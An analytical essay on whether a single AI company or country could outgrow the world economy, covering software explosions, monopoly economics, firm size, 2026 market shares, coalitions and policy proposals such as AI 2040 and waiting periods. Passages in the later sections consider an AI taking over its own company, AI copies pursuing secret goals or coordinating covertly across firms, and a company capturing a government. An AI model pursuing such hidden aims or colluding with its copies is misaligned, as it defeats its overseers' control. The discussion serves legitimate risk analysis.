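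Davidson later decided that he had chosen too early a starting point. The company's AI would keep improving during a software explosion, and its rivals would have nothing comparable until the improvement slowed. The company could use that time to experiment with robots, and smarter AI might learn more from each machine it built. So the doubling time that matters is the one the company has reached by the end of the software explosion, which could be much shorter than a year. Davidson wrote in a note added to the essay that this made a company's success more plausible.

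In the discussion that followed, he suggested a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and a doubling time that starts at one month and then shortens. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would have $16 trillion after six months, or 4 percent of the $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. To reach $400 trillion in that time, each doubling would have to take about 13 percent less time than the last. Davidson still thought the company would probably fail to do this.

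The target of $400 trillion may be too high, because a capital stock worth four times yearly output probably includes many houses, roads and offices that do little for industrial growth. If only a tenth of it counted, the company would need $40 trillion, which takes a little over three fewer doublings. That helps a lot if the doubling time is one month, but if it is one year, the company would still need more than five years.

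At present, the first stage is also out of reach. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that neither could count on staying the sole leader for nine months. One of them would need a sudden advance that the other could not match, and would then have to keep its lead while it bought or built a trillion dollars' worth of factories.

### Would the best AI be for sale?

Kokotajlo thought Davidson overestimated diffusion. As he had in 2019, he expected copying to stay close to its usual human pace. If the leading country made progress 100 times as fast as normal, he argued, its products would be obsolete before engineers elsewhere could reproduce them. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying too.

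Davidson and Kokotajlo were imagining different situations. Davidson assumed that both sides had powerful AI, while Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader did. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost 100-fold if Germany, France and Brazil had equally good AI. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead in a very fast software explosion might be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Germany might then be unable to keep up, even with help from older Chinese AI.

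The remaining disagreement was about timing. Davidson pointed out that a software explosion has to slow down eventually, and the followers will then get AI about as good as the leader's. If factories keep multiplying for many years after that, the followers have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so that the leader would own more than half of the useful capital before its six-month lead ran out. He thought even a country as small as Israel could do this with the same lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it, though he conceded that the United States would soon catch up if it had ten times as many chips.

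The available estimates favour Davidson on this point. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, compared with every year or less for AI algorithms. Robots also take longer to make more robots than AI takes to improve AI. Binder's slow first years add to the delay. None of these estimates accounts for what a vastly superhuman AI might invent. Kokotajlo gave a chance of between 5 and 50 percent that such an AI could design and build self-copying nanotechnology in under three months.

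Kokotajlo also expected fewer leaks. Once AIs do the research, no human needs to know the important secrets, so rivals can't get them by bribing employees or placing spies. He thought a company could stop its AIs from leaking much more easily than a government could silence a whole industry. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they had caused only a small part of past diffusion and that sales and publicity were more important.

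A leader might sell AI without helping its rivals much. Kokotajlo described a company that keeps its best AI for itself and sells the second-best, while its rivals can offer only a much worse third. In this scenario, everyone buys from the leader, but what they buy isn't good enough to let them compete with it. The leader spends the income on minerals and labour to build its own robot industry, and no longer needs money once that industry is larger than the rest of the world's.

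Davidson answered that this requires a single seller. If two American projects were equally advanced, or if one project supplied its model to many companies that sold products based on it, competition would give German firms access to good AI for almost any purpose, including copying American machines. A supplier such as ASML could also hold out for a better offer from another project.

Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around ASML by hiring its staff, outbidding it for its suppliers' parts or taking over the company. Davidson expected this to take many months, because ASML had built its factories from years of its suppliers' output and kept much of its knowledge offline or in its employees' heads. But he conceded that waiting would not work for ASML if the leader could spend years keeping everyone else from building comparable AI, for example by sabotage. He thought this was probably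 Kokotajlo's best argument.

The exchange also suggests that a company might find it easier than a country to avoid helping its competitors. A company is a single organisation and can decide which sales would weaken its position. A country has many companies, and an American AI developer has no commercial reason to prefer an American supplier to ASML or the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. If one company outgrew the rest of the world, its home country might share in the gains. Otherwise, Davidson thought, the American government would have to restrict trade heavily to keep foreign companies from growing along with American ones.

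### Making a lead permanent

Even a country that produced nearly all of the world's output could later lose its lead. Suppose the leader's territory can support an output of at most 100, and the rest of the world's can support 300. The leader grows faster and reaches 100 while the others are at 11, which gives it 90 percent of the total. It then can't grow any further, but the others keep growing to 300, and its share falls to 25 percent.

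Resources in space could make a country's temporary lead permanent, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries divided the solar system's resources in proportion to their economies while the leader still had 90 percent of world output, the leader would keep about 90 percent for good. Forethought's essay leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim nearly all of these resources or only about 60 percent.

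Access to space is already more unequal than economic output. In a November 2026 podcast episode from Forethought, Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out. The first to arrive could also take scarce orbital slots, learn from more attempts and start building with material from space. These advantages might let a country turn a modest economic lead into a much larger one, though it could have most of the rockets without controlling the places they reach.

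A comment under *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that Earth has enough room for growth to give one actor a decisive advantage before anyone builds much in space. Countries could also agree on how to divide future resources before they know who will lead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a deal in which the United States and China agree on fixed shares and install automated systems to monitor and enforce them.

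## Do size and central control favour one agent over many?

A company that outgrew the rest of the world would also have to run most of the world's production. No company today comes close to that size, partly because large organisations are hard to run. The more people a company has, the more time they spend keeping track of one another. They also have aims of their own, so a manager may hide bad news to protect a bonus, and a salesperson may promise things the factory can't deliver.

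Suppose each worker adds $100,000 a year beyond their pay, and coordinating n workers costs $10n² a year. Profit is highest at 5,000 workers, and at 10,000 the cost of coordination uses up everything they add. If AI cut that cost by nine tenths, the most profitable size would rise to 50,000 workers, but growing beyond that would still reduce profit.

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek described another limit in 1945, in reply to economists who thought that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy. In a passage reprinted in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, he argued that no board could ever collect that information, because much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a lorry will return half empty, and another knows about surplus stock in a warehouse. Such facts change quickly and are hard to write down,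 so Hayek wanted the people who know them to make the decisions.

Even a board that had all the facts could not have considered them all. By one estimate, conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second. At that rate, a manager would need 19 days without sleep to take in one day's sales of 10,000 products in 1,000 shops, at 10 bits for each product in each shop.

### When control moves to headquarters

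AI may weaken both of these limits. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) analyses the effect with a model of who should own a company's assets. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. A manager can earn more for the chain by learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort. The parties bargain over the gains afterwards. A manager who owns her café could run it alone if the bargaining failed, so she gets a better deal and has more reason to make the effort.

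Two numbers determine who should own the cafés. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters runs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the value of her effort that she could get without headquarters, between 0 and 1. Let v be the value of a little extra effort when she works with headquarters and only her own café. Leaving out a part that is the same in both cases, her reward for that effort is

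λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and

v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her own.

The first is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager alone could get a fifth of the value, central ownership is better when coordination raises the value of her effort by more than 60 percent. If she could get nothing alone, any benefit from coordination is enough. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even when λ is below this threshold.

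Hayek's argument corresponds to the case where only the manager can hold the local knowledge. A second café is then useless to headquarters without the second manager, so owning both adds nothing to its work with the first manager. The manager's reward under central ownership falls to v/6, and local ownership is always better. AI changes this if it can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can use. For example, a distant computer can use sales records to learn which flavours of ice cream sell in each shop. Once the knowledge can be transferred, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

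Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add the limit on attention by supposing that headquarters can process only K of its N cafés. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, central control is worthwhile only if coordination multiplies the value of effort by at least 12 when headquarters can process information from ten cafés, by 2.4 when it can process information from fifty, and by 1.2 when it can process information from all of them. AI that handles more information therefore makes central control worthwhile for much smaller gains. The calculation assumes that coordination helps equally however many cafés there are, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call a strong assumption.

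The case for local ownership in this model also depends on people needing a reason to work hard. If AI ran the cafés, nobody would have to motivate it with a share of the profits, and control might centralise further than the formulas imply.

Retailing has already moved toward large, centrally run companies. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of sales in the 1970s and have over 40 percent now. This fits the model, but cheap imports and large warehouses also helped big chains, and four companies sharing 40 percent of one industry is still far from a single company controlling the whole economy.

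### Why some decisions stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local even with very capable AI. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to steer itself. AI may do badly in rare situations for which it has little data, and people may want a human judge or doctor. But local decisions don't require independent owners. The Mars rover chooses its own path and still belongs to NASA, and one company could own millions of AIs that make decisions on the spot.

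A stronger objection is that AI can also move knowledge away from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that much of a franchise's hard-won knowledge of areas such as marketing and supply is at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it.

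Goldfarb's argument works only if many people can use the best AI. He expects that they will, because computers and the internet spread widely, and he says Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why AI would be different. One such reason is that a project could hoard its best model. It could sell the restaurant owner a weak model and use the much stronger one to coordinate thousands of restaurants, unless rivals sold something nearly as good.

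### Copies with the same aims

Conflicting aims may be the limit on size that AI weakens most. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, considers a company whose workers are all copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any mental work people can. Every copy tries to do what the chief executive wants, so the company doesn't have to check whether its workers are lazy or lying, and one copy can ask another for the truth. Dai expects such companies to grow far larger than today's. Looking only at efficiency, he sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy.

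Part of the gain would come from mergers between monopolies. Suppose a chip company and an AI company each have a monopoly, every unit of AI service needs one chip, and production costs nothing. At a price of p, customers buy 100 − p units. The chip company does best by charging 50 per chip, and the AI company then charges 75 and sells 25 units. Together they earn 1,875. A merged company would charge 50, sell 50 units and earn 2,500, so it would make more money and its customers would pay less. Human companies can merge for this reason too, but they then have to manage the larger organisation.

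In the discussion under the post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah doubted that shared aims would remove most of the disadvantages of size. Shah had not felt at odds with the large companies he had worked in, but had found their plans too big and complicated to understand. Copies with identical aims would still need to tell one another what they had learned, which would take time. Dai replied that a company could let each division run like a separate firm and step in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger problem, while Dai remained somewhat unsure because Hanson had said that even people with perfectly matched values may coordinate badly.

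In terms of the earlier example, Dai and Shah disagree about how much of the $10n² would remain. If AI removes the part that comes from conflicting aims and the rest still grows faster than the workforce, companies will be larger but there can still be many of them. Company size has a natural limit only if the remaining cost keeps growing faster than the workforce. A company might avoid that growth by splitting into nearly independent divisions, but it would give up some of the coordination that made it worth merging.

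Identical aims can be hard to achieve, because the copies have to share the chief executive's aims and keep them after specialising in different work. Dai compares them with digital copies of human brains, an idea the researcher Carl Shulman had examined. A company that filled every job with copies of one person would have loyal workers, but many would be poorly suited to their jobs. If it copied the best person for each job, the workers' values would differ. Dai thinks an AGI could probably specialise without its values diverging in this way.

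Dai also thought that a country might put its whole economy under one AGI and outcompete countries that refused. Shah asked what countries are competing for, since a country with a less efficient economy doesn't disappear. Dai answered that such a country would fall behind in resources and bargaining power. At ordinary growth rates, a country growing by 5 percent a year needs 36 years to double its size relative to one growing by 3 percent. Dai recalled, though, that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, and called this a warning against predicting the future from theory.

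### Does the leader or the challenger invest more?

Even if a single company could run everything efficiently, it would still have to stay ahead of its rivals. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 why a monopolist might outspend a challenger. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) explains the result and its limits.

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year from its AI model, and a better model would raise this to 120. If a challenger got the better model instead, the two would compete, and the challenger would earn 60 and the monopolist 30. The challenger would therefore pay up to 60 a year for the better model, while the monopolist would pay up to 90, because it would earn 120 instead of 30. The monopolist would even pay up to 70 to buy the better model and never use it, because it would keep earning 100 instead of falling to 30. It bids more than the challenger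 because a monopolist earns more than two competitors together.

This reasoning assumes that whoever spends the most is certain to win. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, assumes instead that more spending only makes a discovery more likely, and reaches the opposite result. Suppose the new model is so good that nobody will buy the old one. A challenger who finds it would earn 120 instead of nothing. The leader already earns 100, so it gains only 20 if no rival is about to find the new model. If the challenger has an even chance of finding it otherwise, the leader expects to earn 50 without the discovery, so making it is worth 70. The leader's gain reaches 120 only when the challenger is certain to succeed. The leader therefore invests less, and the challenger wins more often than not.

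The two results apply to different kinds of advance. When the old product can still compete, a leader may spend more than a challenger, even under uncertainty, because it fears having to share a large market. Gilbert reports examples in which the leader invests at more than twice the challenger's rate. When the new product makes the old one worthless, the leader has more to lose by hurrying.

Today's AI companies fit neither case well, because none of them is a monopolist. A leader that already shares the market has less to protect, and a newcomer may value a small improvement more than any of the established companies does. But a private advance that speeds up research doesn't replace anything the leader sells. The leader can keep earning its 100 while its researchers use the new tool, so Reinganum's reason for a leader to hold back hardly applies.

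Gilbert and Newbery's result also changes if the winner can sell the invention. Salant's (1982) *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* shows that the more efficient researcher then wins the race, whether or not it is the present leader. Production still ends up with one company, because the two can share the higher monopoly profit. But either may buy out the other, so the monopolist can change.

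A lead can also discourage rivals from trying. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues describe a race in which experience makes success more likely. A company racing alone could expect a profit, but if two companies both kept going, they would expect a loss. The company that starts first, even by a day, will be first to gain enough experience to make staying in worthwhile. The follower can work this out, so it drops out at the beginning.

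The follower keeps competing if it has some chance of overtaking the leader. This can happen if the research has several stages and the follower may finish the first one sooner, or if companies see each other's progress only after a delay, which lets a follower catch up before the leader reacts. Both conditions hold in AI, because companies find new methods in an unpredictable order and keep their best models private. Secrecy protects the leader's methods, but it also lets a follower make progress without the leader noticing.

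### Why AI might tend towards monopoly

An AI model is expensive to develop and cheap to run. If a model costs $5 billion to develop and $1 to run for each batch of requests, a company that serves 10 billion batches has an average cost of $1.50 per batch, while one that serves 1 billion has an average cost of $6. The larger company can profit by charging $2, a price that would ruin the smaller one. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded from such costs, and from the scarcity of chips, data and talent, that the market for the best models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.

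A year later, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described a very different market in *Concentrating Intelligence*. OpenAI had been well ahead with GPT-4 in 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had surpassed the original version. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had one of the three best models within 17 months. OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 20 months. High development costs kept out poor rivals but not rich ones, and the leader had to keep paying those costs too because each model was soon out of date.

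Two other advantages may last longer than a single model. Customers' use of a model produces data that can improve the next one, and companies that control phones, office software or online platforms can put their own AI in front of users. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, argue that these advantages and economies of scale could leave the market with only a few sellers, or even one, unless governments intervene. Switching costs, such as losing the benefit of experience with one company's model, also push the market towards fewer sellers.

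### Who had the market in 2026?

Business spending on AI became more concentrated in 2026. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) that businesses were spending $177 billion a year to use AI. According to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on these estimates, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69 percent of the spending, up from 50 percent a year earlier. The article also reports that in the narrower market for API access to language models, Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 percent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31, while Google's fell from 21 to 9.

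Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. One divided by that sum is the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market just as concentrated. By this measure, the API market fell from about 3.5 companies to about 2.5 in a year. The market for AI programming tools is similarly concentrated. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies have 70 percent of it and that one is far ahead of the other.

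Other measures put different companies in front. 方 (2026), in *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*, reports August figures from Ramp, a provider of company credit cards, on how many of its American customers pay each AI developer. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, describes a survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform for building AI agents.

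| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| API spending, September 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Ramp customers that pay the company, August 2026 (方) | 43.5% | 39.7% | – |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

Menlo Ventures has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and its estimates draw on a survey of about 400 American business decision-makers. But TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* also reports that Anthropic earned the most from usage in July, despite charging more than its competitors. Anthropic's lead in spending is therefore probably real, but it doesn't extend to every part of the market. It may not last either. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported in late August that Ramp's data showed OpenAI recovering.

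Many businesses in Marshall's survey use tools from several developers. Only 38 percent of those that had Anthropic's agent platform made it their main one, compared with 69 percent for OpenAI's. A business that already runs two companies' tools can move work from one to the other fairly easily.

Open-weight models compete on price, at about $0.13 per million tokens against $0.70 for closed models. Their share of business use, measured in tokens, rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year, but their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. They stop the leaders from charging much for easy work, although the leaders still collect nearly all the money that could pay for research. The cheaper part of the market is concentrated too. Chinese developers received 89 percent of business spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone accounted for 61 percent.

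None of these shares measures control over the world's resources. Even the full $177 billion would be less than 0.2 percent of world output. The figures matter more for competition between developers, because revenue pays for the next model's chips.

### Would a dominant company be one agent?

The owners, directors and staff of a single company may want different things. OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation and later took billions of dollars from Microsoft through a company that capped investors' profits. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to decide, but the company would have lost the employees' knowledge if they had left. Anthropic exists partly because an earlier group of OpenAI employees left over disagreements with the company's direction.

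On the café model, the staff had such power because people with knowledge that nobody can take from them can bargain with the owners and can carry that knowledge to a competitor. If AI systems did the research, a threat to resign would matter much less. The company would then act more like a single agent, and a few people at the top could carry out a plan that most of today's employees would refuse to work on. In a passage a reader quotes under Dai's post, Bostrom adds that an AI with perfectly loyal parts could pursue secret goals for a long time.

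Whether the AI copies form one agent depends on what they want and how well they work together. *AGIs as collectives* suggests it may be useful to treat cooperating AIs as a single AGI if together they can do more than any one of them. The essay compares them with humanity as chimpanzees might see it. Millions of people who learned from one another took over the world, though no single human was clever enough to do it. The comparison is limited, because humans kept fighting among themselves after they overpowered other species.

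Copies of one model can work for opposing sides, such as two banks using the same Claude model to compete for a customer. If each copy does what its own bank wants, the copies aren't a single agent. But if the copies shared an aim of their own and could coordinate in secret, many companies might depend on one agent without knowing it. We can't tell which is the case from the developer's market share.

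A dominant company would also have a host government, which can tax it, regulate it or take it over. Bostrom's singleton is a decision-making agency at the highest level, so as long as the government can make the company obey, the company is at most part of a singleton, however much of the economy it runs.

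## Can rivals and governments stop a leader from pulling away?

A leading company's host government could restrain it, and so could its rivals if they united before it outgrew them. In Kokotajlo's model of hoarding, the leader gets most of its ideas from research that others publish. Kokotajlo also considered what would happen if the others united and shared their research only among themselves.

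In the earlier example, the leader finds 20 ideas a year, the follower finds 15 and the rest of the world finds 500. If the leader is 100 ideas ahead when all the others form a coalition, the coalition gains 515 ideas a year to the leader's 20 and catches up in under eleven weeks. Even if half of the 500 ideas leak to the leader, the coalition catches up in about five months.

Kokotajlo thought a coalition to pool research would be harder to form than a trading bloc or an embargo. A country that refuses to sell its technology earns less and can afford less research, even if no one organises against it. Pooling research, by contrast, has to be deliberate, and he believed that progress in AI comes largely from a few unusually able people talking face to face.

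The history of the atomic bomb partly supports him. Britain and the United States pooled their research during the Second World War, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos. Fear of Germany held the partnership together. Once that fear had gone, the United States, the stronger partner, ended the sharing with a law Congress passed in 1946. Britain then had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

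Companies would also be tempted to cheat. If ten followers each have 50 private ideas that the others lack, pooling gives every one of them 500. If one member contributes nothing, it still ends up with 500, while the others have only 450. Kokotajlo's point about face-to-face talk may matter less once AI does the research, because a coalition could copy its best research AI to every member's computers, but members would still be tempted to hold something back.

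His other reply was that a successful coalition is just another project, so one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. Whether that is right depends on who controls the results. Ten companies that pool their research and each keep a copy of the resulting AI remain ten agents of similar power, but if one board controls the only copy, the coalition becomes the kind of dominant agent it was formed to stop. Kokotajlo noted that only a few people would control even a broad AI coalition, whereas nearly everyone is part of the world economy.

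### Would the winners turn on one another?

A coalition could also try to outgrow everyone outside it. In Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson considers the objection that the coalition's own members could then be outgrown in the same way. If 100 people each control a hundredth of world output, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Majorities of 14, 8, 5, 3 and 2 could follow, until two people share everything. People who foresee this may prefer a world in which nobody outgrows anybody.

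How strongly this deters them depends on how they feel about risk. If chance decides who survives each round, a member of the first bloc has a 2 in 51 chance of ending up with half the world. Their average share is therefore 1/51, nearly twice the 1/100 each person started with. Someone who cared only about the average would join, while someone who mainly wanted to keep what they had would refuse.

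Davidson gives four reasons why the precedent might not stop a bloc. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, and doubt that any smaller group would find an equally inspiring ideology that excluded them. They might use AI to make binding promises never to split. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could keep half the economy from breaking away.

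He finds ideology and government power the most convincing answers. But the alliance he describes produces 50.5% of world output, and the United States accounts for 25 percentage points of that. With Australia's 1.5, it would have a majority inside the alliance and could leave Europe and Japan behind. A shared belief in democracy might prevent that, though it did not keep the atomic partnership going in 1946. Government power is a better answer for a single country, but it makes control of the government much more valuable.

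### What governments can do

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, calls competition policy a critical tool for spreading the benefits of AI. Competition policy has usually been slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ordered the company to share some of its search data with competitors in September 2025. That took almost five years, whereas leads between AI developers last for months.

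Competition law also depends on showing market power, and a company that hoards its advances may barely take part in a market. Hanson's UberTool sells almost nothing until it is ready to take over other industries, so a court would find no monopoly. Merger reviews are more useful because they happen before the harm occurs. Nvidia gave up its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators objected, and a government could similarly stop an AI company from buying the complements it needs.

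A government could instead force a leader to sell its best AI to everyone. In the earlier research example, a follower with equal computing power began to catch up as soon as it could use the leader's AI. But officials can order a company to share a model only if they know it exists.

Chips are easier to count than ideas, and export controls keep them from foreign rivals, which widens the gap between countries. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three American bills on chip controls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports. A government could also limit how its own companies use their chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, mentions a rule that would reserve 80 percent of a company's computing power for customers and leave 20 percent for research. A company that now uses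 60 percent of its computing power for research would have to cut its research chips by two-thirds. With the exponent of 0.6 used earlier, that would roughly halve the speed of its research.

Nationalisation would stop a company from becoming the dominant agent, but it might produce a stronger national project. Suppose two American companies each have 100 private ideas, and 50 of those ideas are the same. A state that merged the companies would have 150. A foreign rival with 80 would go from being 20 behind each company to being 70 behind the state. In the future that Kokotajlo sketched in 2019, governments nationalise some leading companies and give them effectively unlimited money, so the companies no longer need to sell anything.

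Carvalho fears that governments will help AI companies grow. Under pressure from foreign competition and slow growth, governments might exempt these companies from ordinary rules, making it easier for them to buy up much of the energy and transport industries. Security agencies would then draw the companies into partnerships with the state. States have taken close control of companies in wartime before, as when Ford's factories switched from cars to bombers. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but very bad. It depends on rivals finding it hard to catch up with the leading models.

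A foreign government could use force, for example by bombing or hacking the leader's data centres. It would have to recognise the danger in time, but the CIA's mistake about the first Soviet bomb suggests that governments may fail to. The danger would be especially hard to judge if the leader kept its best models secret.

### Could a company take over a state?

Christiano thinks a major power could pull ahead but a company could not, which assumes the company would have to fight a government. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo replies that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company using AI to make its lobbying and activism more effective, and taking over the American government that way, perhaps with some dirty tricks. He usually also imagines that the company's own AI has already taken over the company.

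The British East India Company is a mixed precedent. It conquered much of India, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. But Parliament began to regulate it closely in 1773, and the British state took over its territories in 1858, after a rebellion.

An AI company with a nine-month lead only has to prevent serious government action for that long, which might take less than full control of the government. Davidson expects such a company to lobby hard, fight competition cases in court and make the government depend on its services. It could truthfully warn that shutting it down would harm the economy. Carvalho adds that AI companies could punish whole countries by cutting off their access. But Davidson notes that a government would have very strong reasons to step in, because the company's factories could make weapons. I think the company's chances would depend mostly on whether officials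 understood this before they came to rely on its AI.

### Would openness keep projects level?

If every project published its advances, no leader could build up a private stock. Bostrom examined this remedy in 2017, when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu still regularly presented their latest AI research at conferences. He thought openness might make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI.

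Bostrom worried mainly that openness would make the race closer. A leader that is six months ahead and needs three months to make its AI safe can do the work and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to one month, the same work puts it two months behind. Bostrom feared that a project might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down or limited its AI.

Openness can also weaken the motive for racing, since an advance that everyone gets is worth less to its discoverer, but it would not remove the motive. Bostrom notes that a developer can profit from being the only one with an idea even briefly, for example by trading on the knowledge that a new technology is about to change a market. The first to build a powerful AI might be able to do much more than trade in that time.

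Bostrom could not say in general whether a rule that made everyone publish their research would speed up progress or slow it down. Such a rule would reduce the profits that pay for research, but it would also reduce duplicated work and fights over patents. Companies would still do some research just to be able to understand and use other people's.

In Kokotajlo's model, if only one company publishes its advances, a secretive leader can use all of them. The leader's private advances are still as valuable as before, while the publishing company no longer has any. A rule that requires every project to publish avoids this, but a leader with more research chips could still stay ahead.

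Bostrom was more confident about openness that lets outsiders see a project's goals and plans and help with its safety work. Such openness reveals much less about how to build a stronger AI, so it intensifies the race less. *Beyond the Binary* recommends releasing models in tiers, with each model's openness based on risk assessments and proven safety. That may be sensible for safety, but the strongest models would probably be the least open, so tiered release would do the least to narrow the lead in the models where it matters most.

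### Publishing everything but the weights

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a much more open regime in AI 2040, a scenario about how the world should handle superintelligent AI. Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look*. In the scenario, the United States and China would agree to ban AI systems from doing rapid AI research, so that superintelligence arrived in about 2040 instead of within a few years. Research data centres would publish their model designs and training methods, but customers' conversations would stay private.

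Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wants to stop projects from hoarding their secrets and let companies in several countries catch up. In the hoarding formula, publishing every method raises the leak rate, d, and slowing AI research lowers the feedback from research, e. In the earlier example of a lead that exploded, doubling d would make the lead shrink instead.

Because the weights stay secret, followers and hidden projects would still have to train their own models. The AI Futures Project thinks large-scale cheating would be difficult because about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in big data centres that governments could inspect.

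Chips would keep piling up while the plan was in force, so if the agreement collapsed after some years, the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power. The plan would therefore let each side destroy the other's newer data centres. This could be done by fitting them with remote switches or by building them in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that an attack would not strike either country's own soil. The plan's authors put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

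*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from the same month, objects that the plan explains how countries could punish each other but not how they would settle disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's new training method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, which has procedures for disputes. It adds that radar can detect a nuclear missile, but experts might never agree that an AI project had become dangerous. A country might then destroy the data centres for some other reason, such as believing that its rival's economy would suffer more.

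China may also see no need for a deal. It is perhaps eight months behind in AI but ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. The AI Futures Project replied that a country falling behind has more reason to want an agreement, and that even a loose one would improve on the present situation. Both replies are reasonable, but the first will not persuade a government that doubts it is falling behind.

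The most serious objection about dominance is that the enforcers could abuse their power. According to the critique, governments could watch almost everything people do with AI, since nearly all of it would run in monitored data centres. A reader added that the countries and companies in charge could agree on a version of the plan that kept the monitoring but dropped the protections for everyone else. An agreement meant to prevent a single dominant agent might then create a very small group of them, or one if they merged. The AI Futures Project answered that other plans would concentrate power more, and that public research would make abuses easier to see.

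### Waiting to use a new model

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a smaller change. An AI company that trains a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to build the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, which would help officials find out about private models. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

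The wait targets the feedback e and does not affect d. Suppose a leader's staff get each new model four months before a follower has anything as good. If only the leader has to wait 90 days, its research AI is about one month ahead of the follower's. If both have to wait, the leader is still four months ahead, although both work more slowly. The leader could presumably still use its new model to design medicines or robots, so the rule would restrain a runaway research project more than a company already trying to take over other industries.

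Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the proposed waiting period but wants a longer one. In the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Since both estimates come from one model, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

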